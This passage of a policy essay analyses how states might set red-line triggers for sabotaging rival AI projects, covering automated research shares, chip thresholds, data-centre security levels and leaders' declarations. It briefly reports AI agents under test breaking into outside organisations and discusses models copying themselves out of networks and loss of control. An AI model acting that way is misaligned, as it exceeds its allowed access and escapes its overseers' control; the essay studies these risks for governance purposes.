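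This speedup is central to the case for MAIM because it could make a small lead decisive. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that the United States or China could gain such an advantage, since the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country with fully automated research might expand its research effort enough to leap ahead to superintelligence. They also expect people to have little oversight while AI systems design their successors, so even the country's allies would have reason to fear that it might lose control of the AI.

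The trigger would also spare most of the AI industry. A company could sell models, build data centres and use AI to help its researchers without activating it. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that a threat tied to this method would push a determined rival towards less risky methods, even if it did not stop the rival from pursuing superintelligence.

### Whether the trigger leaves enough time

Abecassis, in the MIRI paper on MAIM, objects that a state that waits for its rival to deploy automated researchers would be reacting at the last possible moment. The breakout time might be too short for the state to detect the deployment and respond. The smooth progress he expects would also allow salami slicing, because on any given day the rival could have automated only slightly more research than the day before.

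Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt the project. They add that if the line still proved too close to superintelligence, states could use the inspections that MAIM encourages to support earlier lines with wider safety margins.

The two sides are closer on speed than this exchange suggests. In the 2026 published version of the MIRI treaty, which Abecassis co-authored, Scher and colleagues write that AI systems doing AI research may produce substantially superhuman AI within "months or a few years". The harder disagreement is about when a rival government would know that this period had begun. A government that needed two months to respond would have to find out within seven months of its start if superintelligence took nine months to arrive, and within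 two months if superintelligence took four.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line need not be precise, citing cyber deterrence and the law as examples. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and nobody seems willing to test where that threshold lies. Laws also constrain behaviour despite using imprecise words such as "reasonable".

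That argument works best when the forbidden act is easy to recognise and the response can come afterwards. People notice when a cyberattack shuts down a power grid, and a state can punish the attacker later. A laboratory can automate its research without causing any such visible event, and a state that relies on sabotage has to act before the research succeeds. Waiting for an unmistakable case reduces the risk of attacking the wrong project, but it leaves less of the breakout time in which to act.

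### What the 2026 figures reveal

Recent figures from Anthropic can be used to test this trigger on a real laboratory. The company rates its research on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at AL5.

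People were still supervising Anthropic's AI agents, so the company had not crossed the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja defend, which requires full autonomy. But it was running many more agents than in an example Hendrycks gave in 2025, a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

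Claude's 26% share also illustrates the salami-slicing problem. It grew by an average of about four percentage points a month, and it is hard to say which month's increase should have alarmed anyone. Suppose a rival government had secretly set its trigger at 25%. Anthropic would have crossed it between February and August, but it published both figures only on 17 September, so the rival would have learned of the crossing afterwards and still not known its date.

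A trigger set at the first AL5 task would fire too early if that task were trivial, as tidying data files might be. If the trigger instead required all research to reach AL5, a laboratory could avoid it by keeping one person to approve the AI's decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a similar problem in military command, where human oversight could become a reflexive click of "accept". A useful trigger would have to specify how much a supervisor must understand or be able to change, which an outsider would find even harder to check than whether a supervisor exists.

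The 26% figure also depends on many choices Anthropic made. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, then sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how much of each task AI performed, and separate Claude models assigned the ratings. A different sample, set of categories or grader might have produced a different number. A foreign government cannot repeat the measurement without the records, though nothing suggests that Anthropic manipulated the result.

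In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI instead reported its progress against the goal of creating an automated research intern, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that the company defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a fuller "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

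This definition describes what a system can do, so it fits a capability trigger better than an activity trigger. OpenAI could have an intern and use it for very little of its research. The company also gave a figure of 3.1 agent-workdays, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) explains that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Neither claim can be converted into a share of AI-led work and compared with Anthropic's 26%. A government that used the companies' own terms would need a separate trigger for each company.

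As Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out, OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. Anthropic did much the same, except that it used someone else's scale. Outsiders could not tell from these announcements when either company had crossed a line. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

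Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) acknowledges that public tests of models cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking other signs, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. That share should rise as machines replace researchers, but it may have little room to grow, since Hendrycks and colleagues report that leading companies already spend the vast majority of their money on compute.

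Outside evaluators could make the companies' figures more trustworthy. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. They could confirm the 26% figure for the public, and perhaps notice a sudden change before the next announcement. A foreign government would still have to trust evaluators the company had invited.

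Spying may provide the most direct evidence. Anthropic's index draws on Slack messages, and Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a state needs only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on most AI companies. An intelligence service with that access could build a similar index, at least until the company improved its security. But it could not easily show its evidence to anyone else, so a government that sabotaged a laboratory because of it would be asking its allies to accept a secret estimate of how much supervision people were still providing.

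### Earlier lines on chips and compute

Abecassis instead proposes setting the trigger much earlier, at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. The aim would be to stop advanced AI development altogether rather than step in near the end. Abecassis argues that states could monitor and enforce these triggers because factories and large data centres are much easier to observe than a laboratory's division of labour. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier triggers, but as a fallback that relies on better transparency.

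The MIRI treaty illustrates how extensive the monitoring would have to be. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and production would stop wherever this was impossible. A state without inspectors would have to set its threshold far higher, probably near 10,000 chips, the size of cluster that intelligence services can find.

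Thresholds on chips weaken over time, as thresholds on training do. Scher and colleagues note that, at the threefold rate, the size of cluster that needs monitoring falls by two-thirds each year. A threshold of sixteen chips would drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years, and eventually ordinary consumer computers could be dangerous. To prevent this, the treaty also restricts research on better algorithms, so it has to monitor what scientists are working on as well as factories, which are easier to observe. The drafters think verification is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but it would involve interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering.

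An earlier line does not guarantee a long breakout time either, because a state that abandons the treaty could quickly start a major training run as long as large stocks of chips exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if states instead decommissioned existing chips and their supply chain. They chose the more permissive version, which lets states keep chips, to preserve the safe use of existing models.

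Limiting training and automated research means losing whatever benefits more advanced AI would have brought. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some beneficial capabilities, end the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think this is worthwhile because they give great weight to the risk of human extinction. A government mainly worried about its rival's power might disagree, especially if its own companies had to observe the same limits.

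Another problem with a threat based on existing levels of computing is that both countries would already have crossed the line. The deterring state would be demanding that its rival dismantle data centres that had so far done it no harm. It could instead set the line above the largest existing site, perhaps at 2,000 megawatts. But the rival could then build two linked 1,500-megawatt sites, or use better algorithms to do more with the capacity it had.

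## Setting a trigger on security hardening

A rival that expects sabotage can make its training sites harder to spy on or attack instead of shrinking or splitting them. This hardening does not make its AI more dangerous, but it makes it harder for another state to see what the rival is doing and to stop it, and deterrence by denial requires both. Some researchers therefore treat hardening itself as a possible provocation.

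### The comparison with missile defence

Hendrycks and colleagues take this argument from nuclear strategy. A country that could shoot down its enemy's ballistic missiles could strike first without fearing retaliation, so the enemy would have a reason to attack before the defence was ready. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited such defences and kept each country vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings against fortified data centres for the same reason. They think that fortification would be prohibitively expensive, but that even rumours of it could make other states fear a bid for dominance.

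The comparison with the ABM Treaty has limits. The treaty left each superpower exposed to retaliation, which would follow only if it attacked first. MAIM relies on preemption, so a country that leaves its data centres exposed could lose them if a foreign government misreads their purpose. And unlike missile interceptors, which do little except stop missiles, the guards and network controls that keep out foreign saboteurs also keep out ordinary thieves.

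Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind a rival that hardens its project and refuses to talk even after milder sabotage has warned it, so they don't treat all hardening as hostile. But almost any victim of sabotage would improve its security. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether states could sabotage each other repeatedly, since each might strengthen its defences until no methods were left. Hardening after an attack is therefore weak evidence of intent, and Hendrycks and Khoja's condition depends mostly on the refusal to talk.

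### Where a line could fall

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the usual scale for AI security, with five levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate, opportunistic efforts | Guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
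| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disloyal employees | Insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A trigger at SL3 would make little sense, because a state would be threatening its rival for keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Developers may also soon have an official SL3 standard to meet. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, scheduled talks on SL3 and SL5 standards for a workshop in July.

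SL5 is a more plausible trigger. In the preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for attacks comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their primary use case is a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research, so a project that needed SL5 would probably be close to the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja defend. The project would probably also have government backing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms have little incentive to pay for this much protection and that only a government can supply some of it, such as counterintelligence support.

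SL5 is an awkward trigger because of its timing. In 2024, RAND considered the level impossible to achieve, but by August 2026 RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) had concluded that developers could use proven technologies to build SL5 sites for running finished models. The task force that Thiergart and colleagues belong to wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The buildings and special hardware would take years, but once they were in place, a laboratory could go from observable to nearly opaque in those six months.

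A foreign government would also struggle to tell when a rival had reached SL5. RAND says its lists of measures are a starting point for security teams and not a compliance regime, so there is no certificate to show that a project has reached that level. Failed spying wouldn't prove it either, because spies can also fail against weaker defences. The deterring state knows when it has lost its own access, but announcing that loss as its trigger would reveal that it once had access.

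### Whether security can be strong enough but not too strong

Barnett and Scher, researchers at MIRI, write that under a regime of mutual sabotage, security must be strong enough to stop non-state actors from stealing models but weak enough for states to observe and disrupt each other's progress. On RAND's scale, this range would start at SL3 and end somewhere below SL5.

RAND's findings give some support to the idea that the band exists. Of the 38 ways to steal weights that it examined, eight were probably infeasible for criminals, terrorists and other lesser attackers but feasible for leading states. In principle, then, a laboratory could shut out lesser attackers and still be open to a great power. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend roughly this level of security, which would protect models against terrorists and ideological insiders but not against superpowers. They argue that defending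 against superpowers could take years of extreme focus and would drive away many of the foreign researchers that American companies rely on.

It is hard to say where the band ends. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, including states. If so, there is no band, because any laboratory safe from criminals would also be closed to foreign governments. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. In that case, no amount of hardening would stop such a state from spying on a laboratory, and it would not need this trigger.

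The lower edge of the band is probably rising. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable, so protection that stops a criminal group today may not stop the same group in two years. Insider threats narrow the band further, because the programme a laboratory needs to stop a disgruntled employee from selling its weights also makes it harder for a foreign intelligence service to bribe or plant someone.

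The band also has to suit several states. A laboratory at SL4 could probably stop the routine operations of most intelligence agencies, but not a great power that made the laboratory one of its few top priorities. Weaker states might be unable to get in at all. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

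RAND's levels are also an awkward trigger because they measure protection against theft, and a site that is secure against theft could still lose its power supply to a bomb. Very strong digital security could therefore leave a deterring state with only physical attack, the danger Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned of. This is partly why Delaney advises supporters of MAIM not to pursue SL5, though he advises those who would rather the United States race ahead to harden data centres early.

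A band of some width probably exists today for the most capable states, but nobody can measure it well enough to write it into a trigger. It may be more practical to distinguish between the things a laboratory protects. Weights fill terabytes, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise them. Research ideas are much harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes them as spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise, and a researcher can give some away in a short conversation. A laboratory could therefore guard its weights against everyone and still have trouble hiding its general progress from a determined state. That would help the state observe the project, but not disrupt it.

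### Innocent reasons to harden

Most reasons for better security have nothing to do with dominating other countries. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to misuse once stolen, and by 2024 RAND knew of at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Operators also want their sites to keep running. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for "continuity of compute" during deliberate attacks and accidental failures, and a site that can keep running when a power line fails is also somewhat harder to sabotage.

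Developers may also need to protect the outside world from their own models. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want states to avoid fortified data centres, recommend in the same paper that any project automating AI research consider cutting its external network connections so the AI cannot copy itself elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues note that defences against misaligned models overlap substantially with defences against states. For example, isolating a network both contains a model and blocks foreign hackers, whichever purpose the owner had.

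Hardening is also declared policy in the United States. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes draft NIST guidance that carries out the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A company that followed such standards would be doing what its government had publicly asked of the whole industry, so a rival could learn little about any one project from its compliance, though it might still find the policy alarming.

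### The security measures of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR reported in August. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Both developers tightened their controls. OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra and paused part of its training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra*. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

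An analyst in Beijing deciding whether these measures were the start of a protected bid for dominance would find good support for the innocent explanation. The incidents had outside victims, and METR independently investigated OpenAI's, so the companies could hardly have invented them as a pretext. The pauses also delayed the companies' work, which a project racing for dominance would be reluctant to accept.

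But the timing would also fit a bid. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity that summer, and AI was leading a quickly growing share of Anthropic's research. Thiergart and colleagues expect a laboratory to need its strongest protection at roughly this stage. The analyst could not easily check what the new controls were for, and might find that some of China's own sources had stopped reporting because of them.

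A trigger on hardening alone could have fired in August against two companies that were responding to accidents. Hendrycks and Khoja's combined condition would not have fired, because both companies were publishing a good deal about their problems and neither had publicly refused a demand for transparency. An analyst would learn more from what the companies did next. If training resumed on a larger scale behind an isolated network, and Anthropic dropped its plan to embed outside evaluators, accidents would become a much less convincing explanation for the hardening.

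### Visible and invisible hardening

Burying a data centre is the easiest form of hardening to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively difficult. A rival would probably have years to notice the excavation and ask about it. Burial also has few innocent explanations, since a hundred metres of rock doesn't make it easier to stop a disloyal employee or a misbehaving model.

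A remote site is just as visible but much more ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger a city's population. They also expect that China would be alarmed if an American project tried to build superintelligence in a desert compound. Because the location would be the same in both cases, a state that made remoteness a trigger would discourage a precaution that makes conflict less deadly.

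Access controls, staff vetting and isolated networks are almost invisible to satellites. Some stronger measures leave more evidence. SL5 buildings need shielding to stop eavesdroppers from reading stray electronic signals, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend enough of this protection outside classified settings. It would be unusual for a commercial AI company to order such shielding. A sudden departure of its foreign researchers, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpower-proof security to require, would also be unusual. But a rival would have to learn of these signs through procurement records and gossip, and a company working on classified government contracts could produce them too.

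Hardening against spies may also make a project easier to bomb. Thiergart and colleagues' design puts the most sensitive systems in enclaves, each within a single facility, and requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this might make training across distant sites infeasible. A rival that wanted to spread out its training to survive missile strikes might therefore have to accept weaker protection against theft, at least until someone found a way to train securely across distant sites.

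### A usable line and the reassurance to go with it

Of these forms, only burial or heavy armour seems distinctive enough to serve as a trigger, and even then the trigger should also require that the rival refuse to explain it. A drafter might write, "If a rival builds an underground or armoured site with room for more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, we will request an inspection, and we will treat a refusal within 90 days as crossing the line." Construction takes years, so the state could wait 90 days. The state could respond to less visible measures with questions or closer monitoring, but if it responded with sabotage, it would often be attacking ordinary security. This trigger would miss a rival that isolated its network in a normal building, so the state would still need triggers on training or research.

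A government that wanted stronger security without alarming others could announce the measures in advance, say which attackers or accidents they guard against, and keep its largest training sites above ground. In return, the deterring state could promise not to treat protecting weights as hostile. Barnett and Scher suggest going further, with an international ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines and early tracking of AI chips to make secret sites less likely.

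States could also replace the vulnerability that hardening removes. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, and Barnett and Scher ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like. With a shared switch, a developer could lock out thieves and spies while a rival government kept the power to stop the project. The developer would have to trust that government not to use the switch for commercial advantage, and both would have to protect the switch from hackers.

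## Setting a trigger on what leaders declare or intend

Under Hendrycks and Khoja's condition, a hardened project counts as evidence of hostility if its government also refuses to talk about it. Leaders' statements, or their silence, therefore help determine whether another state attacks their data centres. An intent trigger goes further by making the project's purpose the condition, so a drafter has to choose what counts as evidence of that purpose.

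### Declarations, secret decisions and conduct

A public declaration is the easiest evidence to get. If a president announces a programme to reach superintelligence first, other governments learn of it almost immediately and only have to judge whether the president means it and can carry it out.

Evidence of a secret decision would be far more convincing than a public declaration. Suppose a spy copies an order telling a country's laboratories to pursue superintelligence and hide the work. The leaders wrote it for people who had to act on it, so they had little reason to exaggerate. But the deterring state may never find such an order. If it does, it has to make sure that the order isn't a forgery or a contingency plan the leaders never adopted.

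More often, a government infers intentions from conduct, such as what a rival buys, builds and conceals. A training run above a stated limit sets off an activity trigger whatever its purpose, but under an intent trigger the same run is only evidence of the rival's intentions. Two analysts who agree about what the rival has done can therefore still disagree about whether the trigger has fired.

The drafter also has to decide how much intention is enough to set off the trigger. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013), a study of how governments judge their adversaries, sorts states into expansionist, opportunistic and status quo powers. An opportunistic state would like more power and may have plans for getting it, but it won't pursue them while it expects heavy losses. A government that would race for superintelligence if nobody could stop it, but holds back because it fears sabotage,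 fits this description. A trigger based on the wish alone would punish that government even though deterrence is already working on it, so the trigger should require a decision to go ahead.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Political scientists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it. A government that plans to dominate its rivals can promise restraint as easily as one that doesn't, so other states learn very little from the promise alone. A costly signal is a statement or act that a deceptive state would lose a lot by imitating.

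Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands with a public commitment that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by paying in advance, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's game-theoretic model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though being able to do so raises the risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that the model's logic against bluffing doesn't hold in every real case.

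Leaders in this model want others to believe their threats, but a government secretly pursuing superintelligence wants to avoid notice, so it is unlikely to send a costly signal of its ambition. For an intent trigger, costly signals matter mainly because a peaceful government can use them to reassure other states that it isn't racing.

An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose being trusted, and so escaping sabotage, is worth 20 units to a government with a peaceful AI programme. It would lose 5 units' worth of commercial secrets by admitting inspectors, so it admits them. A government that is secretly racing would lose 60 units, because the inspectors would probably find the project. If trust is also worth 20 units to that government, it refuses inspection, and its refusal reveals that it is racing. Both governments would promise restraint in a speech, because neither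 would lose anything by doing so.

But trust may be worth much more to the racing government, which could use it to finish its project undisturbed. If it values trust at 80 units, it will also admit the inspectors and hope to mislead them, so admitting them no longer shows which government is racing. The bigger the prize, the more a government must give up to reassure others. If superintelligence would let one state dominate all others, modest gestures like a brief pause or a single site visit shouldn't reassure anyone very much.

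In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) extends Fearon's scheme by asking when a state incurs the cost of a signal and whether that cost depends on what the state does next. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | How a state might use it to reassure a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Scrapping a half-built training site |
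| Tied hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | Accepting treaty penalties for a secret project |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Signing an irrevocable contract to fund inspectors for ten years |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Leaving chips with a neutral country, which returns them after inspections |

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high. Only reducible costs did so when the cost was low, which is a point in favour of deposits and other refundable arrangements. Quek also distinguishes announcing something from doing it. If the United States announces that it will build a nuclear base abroad, it sinks a cost only when construction starts. Likewise, a government that has announced an AI programme but not yet paid for it has not sunk any cost.

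### How governments have judged intentions

Yarhi-Milo investigated how what observers noticed compared with what these theories suggest they should notice. She studied three cases: the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, the Reagan administration's view of it during his second term, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. For each case she checked whether judgements about intentions changed when the adversary's weapons or costly actions changed, and whether officials cited those changes as their reasons. She also compared political leaders with their intelligence services.

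The two groups relied on different evidence. Intelligence services mostly counted weapons, which they had the staff and expertise to track. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but war broke out more than two years before that date. American estimates of the Soviet Union could also be circular. Analysts projected future Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions, then inferred intentions from those projections.

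Leaders paid more attention to personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances, although Hitler gave up nothing by making them. Chamberlain and his foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, did not concede that German aims were extremely hostile until March 1939, less than six months before the war. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him that Soviet intentions had changed, but his impressions were also supported by Soviet actions that required real sacrifices.

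Prior beliefs also mattered, and two American officials kept theirs despite seeing what the theory calls costly signals. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, continued to see the Soviet Union as expansionist whatever Gorbachev did. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, still thought the Soviets were merely opportunistic after they invaded Afghanistan.

Yarhi-Milo did not assess whether these judgements were correct, which would have required establishing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders intended. She also studied only Western democracies judging non-democratic adversaries, cases for which the records are better. Her findings are therefore firmer evidence of how Washington might misread Beijing than of the reverse.

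The main lesson for drafters is that different parts of one government can read the same intent trigger differently. The intelligence services would probably count chips and data centres, which would make it an activity trigger with an extra step of argument. The president might instead rely on a conversation at a summit. Stansfield Turner, President Carter's intelligence chief, recalled giving way to Carter because Carter had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Turner had not. A written trigger should at least specify who judges intent and what evidence they must consider.

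### Five declarations about AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an American body, made what looks like a plain statement of intent. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch multiyear authority to contract with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project's supplies a priority rating. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

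The commission advises Congress on relations with China (Axios, 2025). It has no laboratories and no budget for a project of this kind. Its unanimous report is some evidence of opinion in Washington, but it can't commit the government to anything.

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless predict how China would respond if the United States adopted the proposal. They imagine the government sending chips to a desert compound, with the stated goal of gaining a strategic monopoly through superintelligence. They argue that satellites would easily spot the site and that China would not wait to accept American dictates or risk an American loss of control. In one of their scenarios, the project overtakes China's but never achieves superintelligence, and Beijing still condemns the bid as a severe escalation. Beijing is reacting to the project's declared purpose, since the balance of power has barely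 moved.

The recommendation's stated goal is American leadership in general intelligence, and it mentions neither a desert compound nor a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues may be right about where such a project would lead, but they are reading a good deal into the text, even though they are Americans with no reason to think the worst of Washington. An analyst in Beijing could easily read more into it.

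A year later, President Trump, who had real authority, used the words "Manhattan Project" too. His executive order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register (2025), launched the Genesis Mission as a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and described the United States as being in a race for global technology dominance in AI. The mission itself sounds more modest. According to Hendrix (2025), it is meant to build a platform that uses federal scientific data to train models and create AI agents. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission'* (2025) says the department leads the work, which aims to double the productivity and impact of American research.

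Trump controls the federal laboratories but not the companies that build the leading models. Unlike a speech, an executive order binds agencies, but only Congress can appropriate new money. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the original Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP, a share that would be roughly $120 billion today. A rival judging how seriously to take the comparison could learn more from the department's budget than from the order's preamble.

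China's best-known declaration, a government plan published in 2017, is less dramatic. It set a goal of global AI leadership by 2030, and Arnold, in AI Frontiers, notes that China's top laboratories describe their ambitions in the language of this national strategy. Chinese companies must assist their government on request, which gives it more control over them than Washington has over American companies. Its goals are therefore a better guide to what those companies may be told to do. But "leadership" could mean selling the most software or ruling the world, and the phrase was in use long before any model could do research.

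OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is much more specific and comes from an organisation that runs the project. But it is a company's target, not a government's. OpenAI has reasons to name an ambitious date, since it needs to attract investors and recruit researchers. Missing the date would be embarrassing but survivable, so the announcement commits the company only weakly. A foreign government might not care about the distinction between company and state, particularly if its own companies have to follow its orders. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already underway.

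In late September 2026 Trump seemed to send conflicting signals. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. Three days later he and six technology companies signed what NDTV Profit described as a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. His remark about brakes concerned restrictions on the industry, in which he has a large say, and was not an order to build anything.

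Gizmodo reported that Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on 4 October to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". A foreign analyst who knew only the force's name and who would lead it could think it was meant to supervise the accord or to start a national project.

The table shows whether a state would make each statement if it were exaggerating its ambitions, and whether it would if it were hiding them.

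| Declaration | A state exaggerating its ambitions | A state hiding a race for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's call for a Manhattan Project | Might encourage it, though a president would be more convincing | Would want its advisers to keep quiet |
| Genesis Mission order | Would say it, since the comparison is free | Might say it, since a science programme is good cover for buying computing power |
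| China's 2030 goal | Would probably claim more | Would say it, since it sounds like industrial policy |
| OpenAI's 2028 target | Would welcome it | Would want companies to stop publishing dates |
| Trump's refusal of "brakes" | Would say it, since it sounds bold | Would probably talk about caution |

The most alarming statements are mostly ones that a government with something to hide would avoid. They don't prove that the United States is harmless, because people in an open political system say many things that no president can suppress. But a trigger based on alarming words would respond to those remarks and miss the vaguer language that a government would use to hide its intentions.

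### What purpose can add

A threat based on intent gives the most warning, as it does in the invented project. A rival that responds to an announcement can still use diplomacy, and the leaders it is trying to persuade haven't yet spent billions on the programme.

Purpose can also distinguish projects that look identical in overhead images. A spy might learn, for example, that a data centre's operator had orders to automate AI research and conceal it, which no measurement of power or chips could reveal.

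Knowing a rival's plans would also help against salami slicing. A document that sets out a series of small expansions leading to dominance shows that the steps are part of one plan.

These advantages are greatest when a decision is secret, but secret decisions are also the hardest to discover. Public declarations give some early warning, but most are aimed at voters, legislators or investors, and politicians have many reasons to talk about winning an AI race even when they are doing little to compete in it.

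Intentions can also change faster than data centres. A government might build a site for scientific research and convert it to automated AI research after an election or a breakthrough by a rival. The deterring state would then have cleared the project because of a purpose its owner no longer had. An apparently hostile intention can disappear just as quickly, but it's unclear how a rival would prove this. Inspectors can confirm that it has dismantled its chips, but not that its leaders have given up a plan. If the deterring state won't accept any evidence of a change of mind, the rival has no way to comply and little reason to stop.

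### Silence and boasting

The simplest way to evade a trigger on declarations is to keep the goal secret. A government can order its laboratories to pursue superintelligence, describe the programme as medical research, and keep making speeches about cooperation. Recruiting staff and raising money are harder without a public goal, but a state that can direct its companies and keep its budgets secret can manage both. China would find secrecy easier than the United States, where Congress debates spending and companies compete for attention. American statements would therefore set off the trigger more often, even if both governments adopted the same wording for it.

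A trigger on conduct is harder to evade, because the rival has to give an innocent explanation that fits what others can see. But the rival can easily find ordinary reasons for buying chips or closing a site, and an honest state would give the same reasons.

Boasting creates the opposite danger. A leader who claims to be close to superintelligence, perhaps to impress voters or discourage a competitor, may convince a frightened rival that it has to act. Yarhi-Milo's cases suggest that a later clarification might not help, because officials who already distrust an adversary tend to accept hostile signals and dismiss reassuring ones as deception or the product of economic necessity.

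Threatening to respond to boasts would probably make leaders more careful. But it would also penalise candour, as a capability trigger can, and deprive the deterring state of early warning.

A drafter can avoid some of these problems by counting only decisions by people who can carry them out, not statements by advisers, companies or candidates on the campaign trail. The wording might be, "We will respond if a rival's head of government orders a programme to gain lasting dominance over other states through AI." The 2024 commission, OpenAI's target and Trump's remark about brakes would not meet this condition. It is less clear whether the Genesis order would. Washington would say that the order concerns scientific research and competitiveness, but Beijing could point out that a head of government signed it and that it describes a race for global technology dominance.

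## How the three kinds of trigger worked in nuclear cases

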